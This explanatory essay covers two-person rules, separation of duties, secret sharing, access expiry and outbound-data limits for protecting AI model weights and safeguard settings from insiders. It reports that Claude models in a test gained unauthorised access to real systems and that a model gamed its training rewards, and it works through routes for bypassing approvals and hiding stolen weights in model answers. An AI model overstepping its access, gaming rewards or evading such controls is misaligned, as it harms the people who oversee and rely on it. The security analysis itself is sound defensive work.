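# Two-person rules and insider-threat controls for dangerous AI capabilities inside frontier developers

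## What there is to guard inside an AI developer, and against whom

A two-person rule requires a second authorised person to approve a sensitive action or be present for it. Armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons, and banks use them for large payments. More recently, frontier AI developers, the few companies that train the most capable AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), have come to have a use for them too. Some of their models can give serious help with a cyberattack, and perhaps with a biological weapon. The public uses those models with safeguards that block such help, but some staff, contractors and outside testers can use them with the safeguards weakened or switched off. A smaller number can reach the files that hold the model itself. Insider-threat controls are meant to stop any one of these people from misusing that access. They include two-person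 rules, limits on who gets access and for how long, background checks, and monitoring of how people use it.

### A model and its safeguards

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude consists of a very large set of numbers, the model weights, which training produces. To run the model, a computer combines the weights with the user's text. A frontier model's weights can fill several terabytes, which is slow to move over a network but fits on a handful of ordinary disks. Anyone who copies the weights and has suitable hardware can run the model elsewhere, and the developer can't monitor that copy or switch it off.

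Refusals and classifiers are meant to keep public users from getting dangerous answers. The developer trains the model to refuse by rewarding it for declining harmful requests, and this behaviour becomes part of the weights. Refusals alone are weak protection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, refers to many widely known "jailbreaks", techniques that defeat the refusals of most current models. Anthropic therefore adds safeguard classifiers to its stronger models. These are separate models that read requests and answers in real time and block dangerous content, such as steps towards a biological weapon or, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the development of malware. A classifier runs outside the main model's weights, so a stolen copy of the weights does not include it. A change of settings can also turn it off.

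Developers have good reasons to run models without these protections. A tester who wants to know whether a model can plan an attack learns little if it refuses, because it may refuse whether or not it has the ability. So developers keep helpful-only models, which are trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking ability. Anthropic had helpful-only snapshots of the model during training and used one in a trial that measured how much it helped people with virology protocols. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions in safety research to test how well the model could evade safeguards.

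Defenders want reduced-safeguard access because looking for a flaw to repair is much the same work as looking for one to exploit, so a classifier that blocks attackers will often block defenders too. Anthropic gives outside cyber evaluators and some early partners models with weaker safeguards, partly for capability tests and partly for this defensive work.

Staff also use models that nobody outside the company can. A developer normally uses a new model internally before releasing it. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before release, and Mythos Preview was available within Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Some internal models may never be released. Anthropic does not plan to release one it calls Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

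### Four routes to a dangerous capability

Delaney and colleagues want developers to count separately who can query an internal model, who can retrain it and who can access its weights. Each of these permissions is a route to a dangerous capability, as is control over the safeguard settings.

Stealing the weights does the most lasting damage. The thief can train the refusals out of the copy, run it without classifiers and pass it on. The developer cannot undo any of this, so the controls have to work before the copy leaves. Anthropic requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights. It also limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, so that moving several terabytes takes longer and is easier to spot.

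An insider can query a reduced-safeguard model without stealing anything, using access their job may already give them. They leave with a few pages of text, far too little for a limit on data flow to catch. Suitable controls include narrow, expiring grants of access, based on the principle of least privilege (each person gets only the access the present task needs), and logs that someone reads. A two-person rule can apply to granting access, but a second person can hardly approve every question.

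An insider can turn a safe model into a dangerous one by retraining it. Someone with permission to fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples they choose, can teach it to stop refusing harmful requests without the weights ever leaving the company's systems. Developers can guard against this by checking the training data and testing the resulting model. In its fine-tuning products, Anthropic filters the data for harmful content and runs automated tests of whether the model still behaves harmlessly. It turns these controls off in a very limited number of cases that involve company personnel and that it describes as especially low-risk.

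Safeguard settings are an easily overlooked target for insiders. They determine whether a classifier acts on a given stream of requests, and somebody has the right to edit them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case, apparently an oversight, in which a flag meant only for internal use disabled the biological-weapons classifiers on contractors' traffic for eleven months. The same flag disabled logging, so no reviewer saw the traffic. An insider could do the same deliberately. Separation of duties guards against this by preventing whoever proposes a change to a safeguard setting from also approving it or controlling the record of it.

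### Who the insiders are

An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's systems, including employees, contractors and vendors' staff. A malicious insider sets out to do harm or to steal. Delaney and colleagues mention personal grievances, ideology and work for a foreign adversary as motives. A coerced insider acts under threat or blackmail and may have passed every background check honestly, so a confidential way to report the pressure may do more good than any amount of screening before hiring.

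A careless insider means no harm but breaks a rule or misconfigures a system, creating an opening that someone else or, with today's models, the AI itself can exploit. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models, running without cyber safeguards for a test, gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. On the human side, the cause was that an outside evaluator's environment had been misconfigured and left the internet within reach. A month later the company said it was building controls to keep its own employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Background checks would not have helped with either problem, but a second reviewer might have, since a two-person rule does not depend on anyone's motive.

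Anthropic also divides insiders by what they can access. It defines sophisticated insiders as those who have standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access to them. All other insiders are unsophisticated, or basic. The labels are a little misleading because they depend on access, not skill. A trained spy in the sales department with no way to access those systems is a basic insider. Delaney and colleagues use "sophisticated" more loosely, for example to describe insiders who work with a state intelligence service.

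The difference between basic and sophisticated insiders matters because Anthropic's stated protections for its stronger models cover only the basic ones. The phrase "can request temporary access" is broad and presumably makes much of the technical staff sophisticated insiders. The definition also considers only access to systems that process weights, so a person who can question a helpful-only model all day but has no access to those systems counts as basic.

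### What an insider would gain

Inside access adds to the danger only to the extent that it gives a person more help than they could get from a public model. Delaney and colleagues treat this extra help as the quantity to measure, because the case that an internal model is safe to use in-house gets stronger if the extra help is negligible. The evidence now suggests that the extra help is large for cyberattacks, but the evidence on biology is harder to interpret.

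The best cyber evidence is *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, dated 1 December 2026, from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body. Zero Energy is the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the institute spent five months building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness planted for models to find.

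Two OpenAI models broke in without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on an easier range, a small and weakly defended network. It finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

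Some of the test conditions made the task easier for the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A company with alert defenders would be a harder target. The AI Security Institute also ran the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, and it warns in the abstract of its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the results do not reflect public deployment. That caveat does not apply to an insider with reduced-safeguard access, who also works with safeguards disabled, so on this point the test is closer to the insider's position than to the customer's.

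Results on real products are more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, covers challenges built on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top class, "Elite".

OpenAI nonetheless rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability when it launched the model in November, and the institute said its results support the rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. GPT-6.2 Astra is on public sale, and safeguards keep paying customers from using the ability the institute measured,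 but some insiders can use the model without those safeguards.

The best-known figure for biology, already old, comes from a 2025 Anthropic uplift trial, which compared people who had a model's help with people who did not. Participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could search the internet. The other group also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed, so this trial too measured something close to what an insider would have. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports that the Claude group scored 63% (give or take 13 points) and the control group 25%, an uplift of 2.53 times. That was below the 2.8 times Anthropic had set as its threshold for stronger protections, but the company adopted them anyway because it could no longer rule out needing them. Every participant's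 plan still contained critical failures.

Later models know more, but Anthropic did not repeat the trial on Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, and relied on automated tests instead. Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on one long virology task, against a threshold of 0.8. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 48%, compared with 22% for human experts. Anthropic acknowledges that it is uncertain how far such scores carry over to months of laboratory work, partly because experts disagree about how much that work depends on hands-on skill that can't be learned from text. Anthropic judged at the time that the model could not yet help well-resourced groups make novel weapons.

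By August Anthropic's judgement had shifted. The Next Web reports that the company now thinks its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors but still fall below its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had meanwhile rewritten that threshold, which used to cover AI that can "significantly help" such actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It would have been harder to say that the models fell short under the old wording. WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported in September that Anthropic had found unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons, which is some evidence of demand.

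All of these results concern models that the public can use in some form, or older models. The strongest models have not been released. In August, Anthropic disclosed a modest gap, with Model 2 scoring about 1.5 points above Mythos 5 on the company's own capability index, with wide error bars. Accounts from three months later describe a much larger one. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, draws on more than two dozen sources who say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. The sources are anonymous, but outsiders can see part of the gap, since an Anthropic mathematician had already used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

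People at both companies are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson is right, at least about insiders, because holding a model back prevents misuse by the public but leaves staff, contractors and invited partners restrained only by the company's internal controls. Delaney and colleagues also observe that a public launch brings outside testing and scrutiny, which such a model may never get.

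## How a two-person rule works, and what it can and cannot stop

When a developer withholds a dangerous model from the public, its staff still need to work on it. Suppose an engineer asks to read the weights because a test keeps crashing. The engineer may be honest, or may plan to copy the weights while fixing the crash. A two-person rule has to let an honest engineer through quickly and stop a thief, even though both would file the same request.

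### One request from start to finish

The engineer begins by giving a reason. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a procedure for access to model weights in which an employee proves their identity with a physical security key, writes a justification and gets authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. Software can do little with a justification in free text. *Design for Least Privilege* (Barrett, Joyner and colleagues), a chapter on how Google limits its engineers' access, recommends a reference to a bug, ticket or customer case instead. If a support worker opens a customer's payment details, software can then confirm that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. For the engineer, software could confirm that a crash report exists. This check stops someone who types in a random number, but not a thief who has a real crash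 to fix or who files a false crash report first.

Someone then has to choose the approver. In the design in Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (July 2023), the employee asks a coworker. This is simple, but it lets a dishonest employee pick a colleague who approves requests without reading them. Software could assign the approver instead, but not everyone is suitable. A teammate knows the work well enough to notice an odd request, but may also be a friend who wants the project finished. Barrett and colleagues describe this tension for people who audit access afterwards, and it applies equally to people who approve it. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, from the American standards agency NIST, suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

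How well the approver can check a request depends on what the engineer asks for. A request can be narrow, such as running one diagnostic program on one file, or broad, such as joining a group whose members can do anything on the systems that hold the weights. Barrett and colleagues prefer narrow requests because the approver knows exactly what will happen. But if nobody has built the diagnostic program, the engineer has to ask for the broad access, and the approver must either grant all of it or refuse.

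Approvers can find it awkward to refuse a request. Barrett and colleagues give the example of an engineer who feels unable to turn down a manager, a senior colleague or someone standing over their desk. They consider the system of little value unless people can say no. Their remedies include letting the approver refer a doubtful case to a security team afterwards and having someone independent audit a share of all approvals. Both remedies work better for a configuration error than for stolen weights, which nobody can get back.

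An outside attacker may be able to get around a two-person rule without persuading an approver. If all staff use the same centrally managed type of computer, an attacker who can break into one can probably break into several, then file the request from one and approve it from another. Google's remedy is to have the requester confirm very risky operations on a separate, well-protected phone. This doesn't stop a malicious requester, who would simply confirm the request, so Barrett and colleagues recommend combining it with a second person's approval.

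Once a request is approved, a computer has to grant the access and block anyone without approval. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a system that checks code and configuration before they run on the company's production machines, to keep any employee acting alone from reaching user data "directly or indirectly" without authorisation. The indirect route matters because an engineer who can't open a file may be able to change a program that can. For the same reason, Google recommends peer review of code and configuration changes as well as of access requests. This step usually fails because there is a way around the check. When Anthropic announced its two-party control in May 2025, its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls."

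The engineer's permission should then expire. Anthropic's grants expire automatically, and by February 2026 it also required holders of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour. The hourly login mainly hinders someone who has stolen a session, since the engineer can log in again. Expiry can't retrieve a copy that someone has already made, but it reduces the number of people who could make one on any given day.

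Expiry fails when renewal becomes automatic, or when some accounts never go through the approval system. Anthropic's 2023 design gave nobody persistent access to critical production systems. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a security drive begun in April had reduced how many human and automated accounts had standing access to systems holding weights or customer data. The company therefore still had such accounts to remove nearly three years after it published the design. NIST's catalogue includes a periodic review of everyone's privileges, which should catch accounts like these.

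A log should record what the engineer did with the access, such as running a particular diagnostic on a particular file. An entry that shows only that a session was opened is nearly useless, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around tools that record the commands typed in a session. The insider may also try to delete the evidence. An earlier edition of NIST's catalogue, reproduced in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, includes a control that requires two people to approve moving or deleting audit records.

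Finally, someone has to review the log. Google has teammates review one another's use of emergency access, because a peer will notice if a coworker keeps opening something they don't need. A central team looks for patterns that no single team could see and can set tripwires that few people know about. These reviews matter because the approver judged only the stated purpose and didn't see what the engineer did with the access. If the engineer fixes the crash and also copies the weights, every step before the review will have looked normal. The review may come too late to prevent the theft, but it gives an insider who expects it a reason not to try.

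### Joint presence, divided duties and divided secrets

Joint presence deals with misuse after approval by having a second person watch the whole task, with the power to stop it. Barrett and colleagues describe a digital equivalent in which an administrator works through a restricted intermediate computer and a peer may have to approve each command. The observer has to understand what they see, and the company pays two people for one person's work. That expense is reasonable for an hour spent moving weights to a new data centre, but hard to justify for a month of research.

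Separation of duties, which assigns requests, approvals and records to different people, adds less work than a two-person rule because it divides tasks that several people would do anyway. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a copy of NIST's catalogue, gives the example that security staff who administer access should not also administer the audit system. The separation tends to weaken as people change jobs and keep their old permissions, until one person can do every part of the process.

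Split knowledge divides a secret so that nobody holds all of it. A crude way to do this is to give each of two people three digits of a six-digit combination. Neither can open the safe directly, but each has only a thousand combinations left to try instead of a million. If one forgets their half or leaves the company, the other has to work through those combinations to open the safe.

In *How to Share a Secret*, the cryptographer Adi Shamir (1979) begins with an old puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it but no five can. With ordinary padlocks, they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys. Shamir's method uses a curve instead of padlocks to divide a secret among n people so that any k of them can recover it. This is called a k-of-n scheme.

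In a small example, the secret is the number 4, and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The line y = 4 + 5x, whose slope of 5 was picked at random, has the values 9, 14 and 19 at x = 1, 2 and 3. Dividing each value by 11 leaves the remainders 9, 3 and 8. Each person gets one of these remainders and knows which x it belongs to.

If the first two people meet, they can work out the slope. From 9 to 3 is a fall of 6, which in remainders of 11 is the same as a rise of 5. Going back one step from x = 1 to x = 0 gives 9 − 5 = 4, the secret. The first person alone knows only that the line passes through 9 at x = 1. Each possible secret from 0 to 10 fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so this person has learned nothing about the secret, whereas someone with half a safe combination has far fewer combinations left to try.

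For larger groups, the line becomes a curve whose equation has more terms. To require k people, choose random numbers for the coefficients a₁ to aₖ₋₁ in

q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

where D is the secret, and give person i the value q(i). All the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime number larger than both D and n. Any k values determine the curve and therefore D, while k − 1 values leave every possible D equally likely.

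With five pieces and a threshold of three, the group can lose two pieces and still recover the secret, and a thief who gets two of the remaining three learns nothing. The group can also replace the pieces without changing the secret. In the small example, changing the slope to 2 gives new pieces of 6, 8 and 10. A thief who stole the first person's old 9 and later gets the second person's new 8 will calculate the wrong secret, 10.

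Shamir imagined a company that gives its executives magnetic cards, each holding a piece of the key used to sign cheques. A machine can sign with any three cards, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The machine rebuilds the key briefly and then destroys it, but someone who can tamper with the machine could keep a copy. This problem is bigger for an AI developer that encrypts its stored weights and splits the key among several people, because the weights must stay in usable form the whole time the model is answering questions. Shamir also suggested giving the company's president three pieces so that the president can sign alone, which is convenient but removes the protection against a dishonest president.

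### Emergencies, and the people who run the approval system

Some emergencies can't wait for a second person's approval. Engineers call an emergency route around the normal controls a breakglass mechanism. Barrett and colleagues would restrict it to the team that keeps the service running, monitor every use and test it regularly. They say at least one kind should work only from particular rooms with extra physical security. NIST also allows for an audited override, for example when human life is threatened, and tells organisations to consider the danger of requiring two approvals when public safety needs an immediate response.

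At an AI developer, the urgent actions mostly take access away: stopping a model, closing an account or cutting a network connection. One person should be able to do these alone, since a malicious shutdown costs money but the company can reverse it. There is usually time to wake a colleague before someone reads weights or switches off a safeguard classifier. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a broad grant of access, approved by a second person, can serve as the emergency route, with solo access as a last resort. They also warn that breakglass use can become routine. An insider could exploit that, or wait for a real outage and use the confusion as cover.

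An administrator who can edit the approval system may be able to get around a two-person rule without misusing an emergency, by adding an accomplice to the list of approvers, extending an expiry date or exempting an account. In Barrett and colleagues' example of how a company might grade access by risk, the ability to bypass normal controls is high risk for every kind of data, including data that anyone in the company may read. At Google, a central framework lets engineers add a two-person requirement to an action by changing a configuration file. Presumably a change to the same file could remove the requirement.

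The obvious remedy is to require two people to approve changes to the two-person rule itself. Cloudaware's *CM-5(4) Access Restrictions for Change* reproduces NIST's version, which requires two people to authorise changes to system components the organisation selects. A developer would need to select the list of approvers, the access policy, the expiry settings and the log settings. Somebody still administers the software that enforces this second layer. A company can't add layers for ever, but it can make the last one depend on something no administrator has alone, such as a master key that takes three of five people to assemble.

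### The chance that a bad request gets through

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of approver matters. Suppose each colleague has a 1% chance of wrongly approving a malicious request. If software assigns one approver at random and the requester gets one attempt, the request succeeds 1% of the time.

If the requester can instead choose among k colleagues and keep asking until someone agrees, all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^k, so the requester succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 50 colleagues, that is about 39%. Each colleague is as careful as before, but the requester has 50 chances to find a careless moment. Requiring two approvals does not fix this if the requester can look for both among the same 50 people. The chance of finding two who agree is about 9%, still nine times the chance of success with one assigned approver.

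Real colleagues also differ in how likely they are to approve a bad request. If 49 of the 50 would never approve one and the other approves everything, random assignment lets a bad request through 2% of the time. If the requester can choose the approver and knows which colleague approves everything, it gets through every time.

Random assignment alone isn't enough, because a refused requester can withdraw the request, reword it and get a new approver. Ten such attempts succeed about 10% of the time, and 50 bring the chance of success back to 39%. A record of refusals prevents this if someone acts on it. Suppose a refusing colleague reports the request with probability r, and a report ends the attempts. A requester who keeps trying until then succeeds with probability p / [p + (1 − p)r], where p is the chance that any one approver agrees. That is 1% if colleagues report every refusal, about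 2% if they report half, and about 9% if they report one in ten. Even patchy reporting removes most of the advantage of trying again, and it takes little effort. An approval system that logs grants but discards refusals loses this protection.

Two assigned approvers can reduce the risk much further. If they make mistakes independently, a bad request gets past both with probability p², or 1 in 10,000. But a convincing forged ticket or pressure from the same manager may lead both to make the same mistake. If b is the fraction of cases in which a shared cause makes the second approver repeat the first one's mistake, the probability becomes p[b + (1 − b)p]. With b = 0.1, that is about 1 in 920, roughly eleven times the probability with independent mistakes but a ninth of the probability with one approver.

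A third approver exposed to the same shared cause would only improve the odds to about 1 in 1,000. The company would do better to choose a second approver from another team, who uses a different type of computer and reports to a different manager. Whether the checkers are independent also matters when two people check drug doses in hospitals or settings in cockpits.

This arithmetic does not cover collusion. If the approver is an accomplice, p is 1 for that person, and the only defence is to keep the requester from choosing them. Even an honest approver cannot stop an engineer who makes a proper request and misuses what was approved an hour later.

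### Approval fatigue

The assumed 1% is probably too optimistic for people who approve requests all day. The clearest admission from an AI developer is about staff who check an AI agent's commands, a somewhat different task from checking a colleague. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, usually shows the user any command that is not on their allowed list before running it. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that this review "appears to be weak" even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant to the task. It thought users likely stop being careful because the overwhelming majority of reviews turn up nothing malicious. Most users had also set the tool to approve code changes and simple commands automatically. Anthropic also has an AI model check a sample of the commands.

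It is hard to blame users for approving requests without reading them carefully. Suppose an approver handles 20 requests each working day, about 5,000 a year, and one request in 100,000 is malicious. The approver will see a malicious request about once every 20 years on average. Careful reading takes time every day and would usually catch nothing for years. Requests for weights are presumably much rarer than agent commands, so fatigue should be a smaller problem there, provided the company keeps them rare. Narrow tools help, because an engineer who can run a diagnostic program without seeing the weights doesn't need to request access to them.

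Showing people only the suspicious cases doesn't guarantee attention either. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that automated monitors had flagged flaws in some of its training environments, the practice tasks from which its models learn. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

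A developer could measure fatigue by planting fake malicious requests and counting how many its approvers pass. The fakes would also give the approvers something to find. If the approvers catch all of 20 fakes, the developer can conclude only that they probably pass less than about 14% of malicious requests. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, it would need them to catch about 300 in a row.

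### Anthropic's 2023 case, and the cost in time

Anthropic argued for two-party control in 2023, while it was still building its own version. It said frontier models need far stronger protection than other commercial technology, and cited as examples vaults that need two people with two keys and review rules in manufacturing, food, medicine and finance. It wanted the control on every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying frontier models, and proposed that governments make it a condition of their contracts with AI companies and cloud providers.

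Anthropic's 2025 report describes a narrower two-party control, which covers access to model weights. Anthropic says it makes the compromise of any one account less likely to expose them. The 2023 post also presented the control as a defence against insiders. The change may only be wording, but it fits the company's decision not to claim protection against sophisticated insiders.

The 2023 post also said that "even emerging AI labs, without large enterprise resources, can implement these controls." This is about half right. The approval step itself takes few resources, because large cloud providers sell ready-made services for managing permissions, and a small laboratory has few people who need the weights and few requests to approve. A requester there also has fewer colleagues to ask until one approves. On the earlier assumptions, a requester with five colleagues to ask succeeds about 5%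 of the time, compared with 39% for one with fifty.

Making the approval impossible to bypass takes the most work. According to the same post, the control depends on "the gamut of cybersecurity best practices" to work correctly. Anthropic's 2025 programme had more than 100 new controls and 5.2% of the company's employees in security or related roles, and it still had bypasses to close. In a laboratory of 40 people, 5.2% is two people, who would have to run the approval system, watch the logs, cover nights and holidays, and approve each other's changes. The possible approvers would also know one another well, which raises the chance that the same thing fools two of them.

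The surrounding work is also a burden for larger companies. During the security drive that began in April 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, took some researchers off model training, and paused most new product features. Most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work by early summer. Two-person approval was at most a small part of this drive, so the figures suggest how much effort the whole system around such a rule can take.

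The delay from approvals is easier to estimate, again with invented numbers. Suppose a company of 1,000 people makes 30 requests a day for its most sensitive systems, and each takes the approver three minutes and keeps the requester waiting for 20. Over 250 working days, this takes 375 hours of approvers' time and 2,500 hours of waiting, or about 1.6 working years if the requesters do nothing else while they wait. That is less than 0.2% of the company's labour. If one insider a decade tried to steal the weights, the approvals would take about 16 years of one person's work per attempt, which is little compared with the value of a frontier model. Some delays would be worse than average, such as when a training run stops at three in the morning and expensive hardware sits idle until an approver wakes up. An on-call rota for approvers would prevent most of these delays.

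Applying the same rule to every command an AI agent runs would be impractical. At 100,000 commands a day and three minutes each, the company would need 625 people just to approve them. Barrett and colleagues therefore want companies to classify access by risk, with no permanent access to the most sensitive data and looser rules elsewhere. They would leave source code open to most engineers, even at some risk, because engineers learn from it and fix faults outside their own area. Open access also makes it harder to slip in bad code, because more colleagues can read it.

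## Guarding the model weights

A ban on permanent access suits the model weights better than anything else a developer owns, but the developer can't lock them away because it uses them constantly. Training changes them, researchers study them, and every answer to a customer comes from a machine that holds a copy.

### Where the weights sit, and who needs to touch them

During training, thousands of chips hold the weights in working memory, and the software regularly saves a complete copy, or checkpoint, to storage. Engineers need ready access to these checkpoints so they can return to an earlier one when a run goes wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. A long training run therefore produces many copies, and the last few are nearly as useful to a thief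 as the finished model.

Finished weights in storage are the easiest to protect, since the company can encrypt them and keep the key elsewhere. Serving the model, or running it for users, spreads the weights much more widely. One copy of a large model fills the memory of several chips, and a company with many customers runs many copies in many buildings, most of which may belong to other companies. Habryka, whose criticism of Anthropic is discussed below, infers from the regions where customers can buy Claude that Amazon, Google and Microsoft each hold its weights in many data centres.

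Model copies that serve the public can be as dangerous if stolen as the ones a company withholds. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic sells Fable 5 generally and offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, but the two have the same weights. Fable 5 has broader blocking classifiers. A thief who copied the weights from a server used by ordinary Fable 5 customers would have Mythos 5 without any classifiers.

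Few people need to read or copy the weight files. Engineers who run training jobs move and restart checkpoints, infrastructure staff load weights onto new machines, and some researchers study the numbers inside the model. Almost everyone else only sends the model questions and reads its answers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a page that records successive versions of its safety policy, includes a plan from October 2024 to give researchers tools that work without direct access to weights. Its *Previous goals* (2026) lists a more ambitious idea from February 2026, a pilot in which all work with its models, even research and training, would go through a software interface. The company chose other projects that April. Such an interface would be hard to design for researchers who study the numbers inside a model, because the data they need might be enough to rebuild it.

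### What the other controls add to a second approval

The second approval described in the previous section determines who gets access to the weights. The other controls limit what that person can do with the access, or prevent people from bypassing the approval.

Hardware keys, like hourly logins, mainly stop outsiders. A stolen password is useless without the key, but an employee who decides to steal the weights already has the key.

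A software allowlist, which lets a computer run only approved programs, adds a little protection. Anthropic uses one on staff devices, along with software that detects attacks, to block "less sophisticated malware". An allowlist can also stop an insider from running a homemade copying tool, but ordinary administrative programs can copy files too and are probably on the list.

A more patient insider could change a program that already has permission to read the weights. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, a named team responsible for critical parts, and a cryptographic signature on every change to show who made it. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes, which saves reviewers' time but may mean that an insider only needs to make a malicious change look routine.

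Network segmentation divides a company's systems into zones with restricted connections between them. An engineer with permission to repair one storage system can't use that access to reach the serving machines. Since spring 2026, Anthropic has also required its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a program can no longer obtain data merely by running on the right network.

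Fake model weights are an inexpensive way to detect unauthorized access. In 2024, Anthropic planned to place some among its real files and monitor the fakes. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so any attempt is worth investigating. This should work well against an intruder who is exploring the system, but poorly against an engineer who handles the real files every week and knows their names.

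Encrypting stored weights doesn't protect them during serving, when the chips need them unencrypted. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere except in a protected area of the chip's own memory. To get the decryption key, the chip sends a separate key server a signed statement of exactly which software it has loaded. The server releases the key only if that software is on an approved list. An administrator who loads a program to copy the weights gets no key, even with full control of the machine. But anyone who can edit the list could approve that program, so changes to the list need a two-person rule. In February 2026 Anthropic considered studying whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development, but it passed over this candidate too in April.

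### How far a limit on outbound data goes

Most of these controls are common in security-conscious companies. Anthropic singles out its limit on outbound data as more specific to AI, because the large size of the weights makes them slower to steal. Two terabytes is 16 trillion bits, and dividing that by the connection speed in bits per second gives the time a thief needs.

| Outbound limit | Time to send 2 terabytes | Share sent in the first 8 hours |
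|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes | All of it |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 18% |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 0.2% |

The limit gives the company time, which helps only if someone notices the transfer. At 100 megabits per second, a security team that investigates overnight alarms the next morning would probably be in time to stop it, but a team that reads its logs monthly would not. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, but it gave no figure.

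A thief can also cut the 185 days to 46 by compressing the weights. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, and rounding it to 4 bits shrinks the file to half a terabyte but usually loses only some of the model's quality. If the limit applies to each connection instead of the total rate, a thief who opens ten connections needs less than five days. A company therefore has to cap the total rate and watch for transfers too slow to look unusual on any one day.

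Some data has to leave the developer's servers because customers pay for the model's answers. If a group of machines sends out 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) per second, at about four bytes each, its output is about 3.2 megabits per second. A thief who replaced all the answers with weights could send out two terabytes in 58 days, but customers would report the gibberish. Altering the wording of real answers so that each token hides one bit of the weights would be harder to notice, but would take about five years.

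Anthropic has a prototype that could make this hiding harder. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals updated in October (Anthropic, 2026), it runs on live traffic and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it mainly to detect tampered models, but answers altered to carry hidden data should presumably fail the same check.

The company itself needs to move weights quickly. Loading a model into a new data centre at 1 megabit per second would take half a year, so the company must have a faster route that the limit doesn't cover. An insider trying to steal the weights would look for that route first, so there is a good case for requiring two people to be present whenever it is used.

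Limits on network traffic don't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk. Two terabytes fit on a portable drive smaller than a phone, and copying them at a gigabyte per second takes 33 minutes. Long-established defences against this include disabled ports, encrypted disks, guards, and a second person present when anyone removes hardware. Anthropic lists layered office security and secure destruction of storage media among its measures. In October 2026 it added data-centre physical security to its goals because it is now building its own data centres.

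The limit also doesn't stop someone from using the model without moving it. The Next Web reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, with no biological classifiers blocking their requests. Nobody took any weights. A person can also collect a model's answers and train another model to imitate them, which developers call distillation. A billion tokens of answers take up about 4 gigabytes, which someone could send out in nine hours even at 1 megabit per second.

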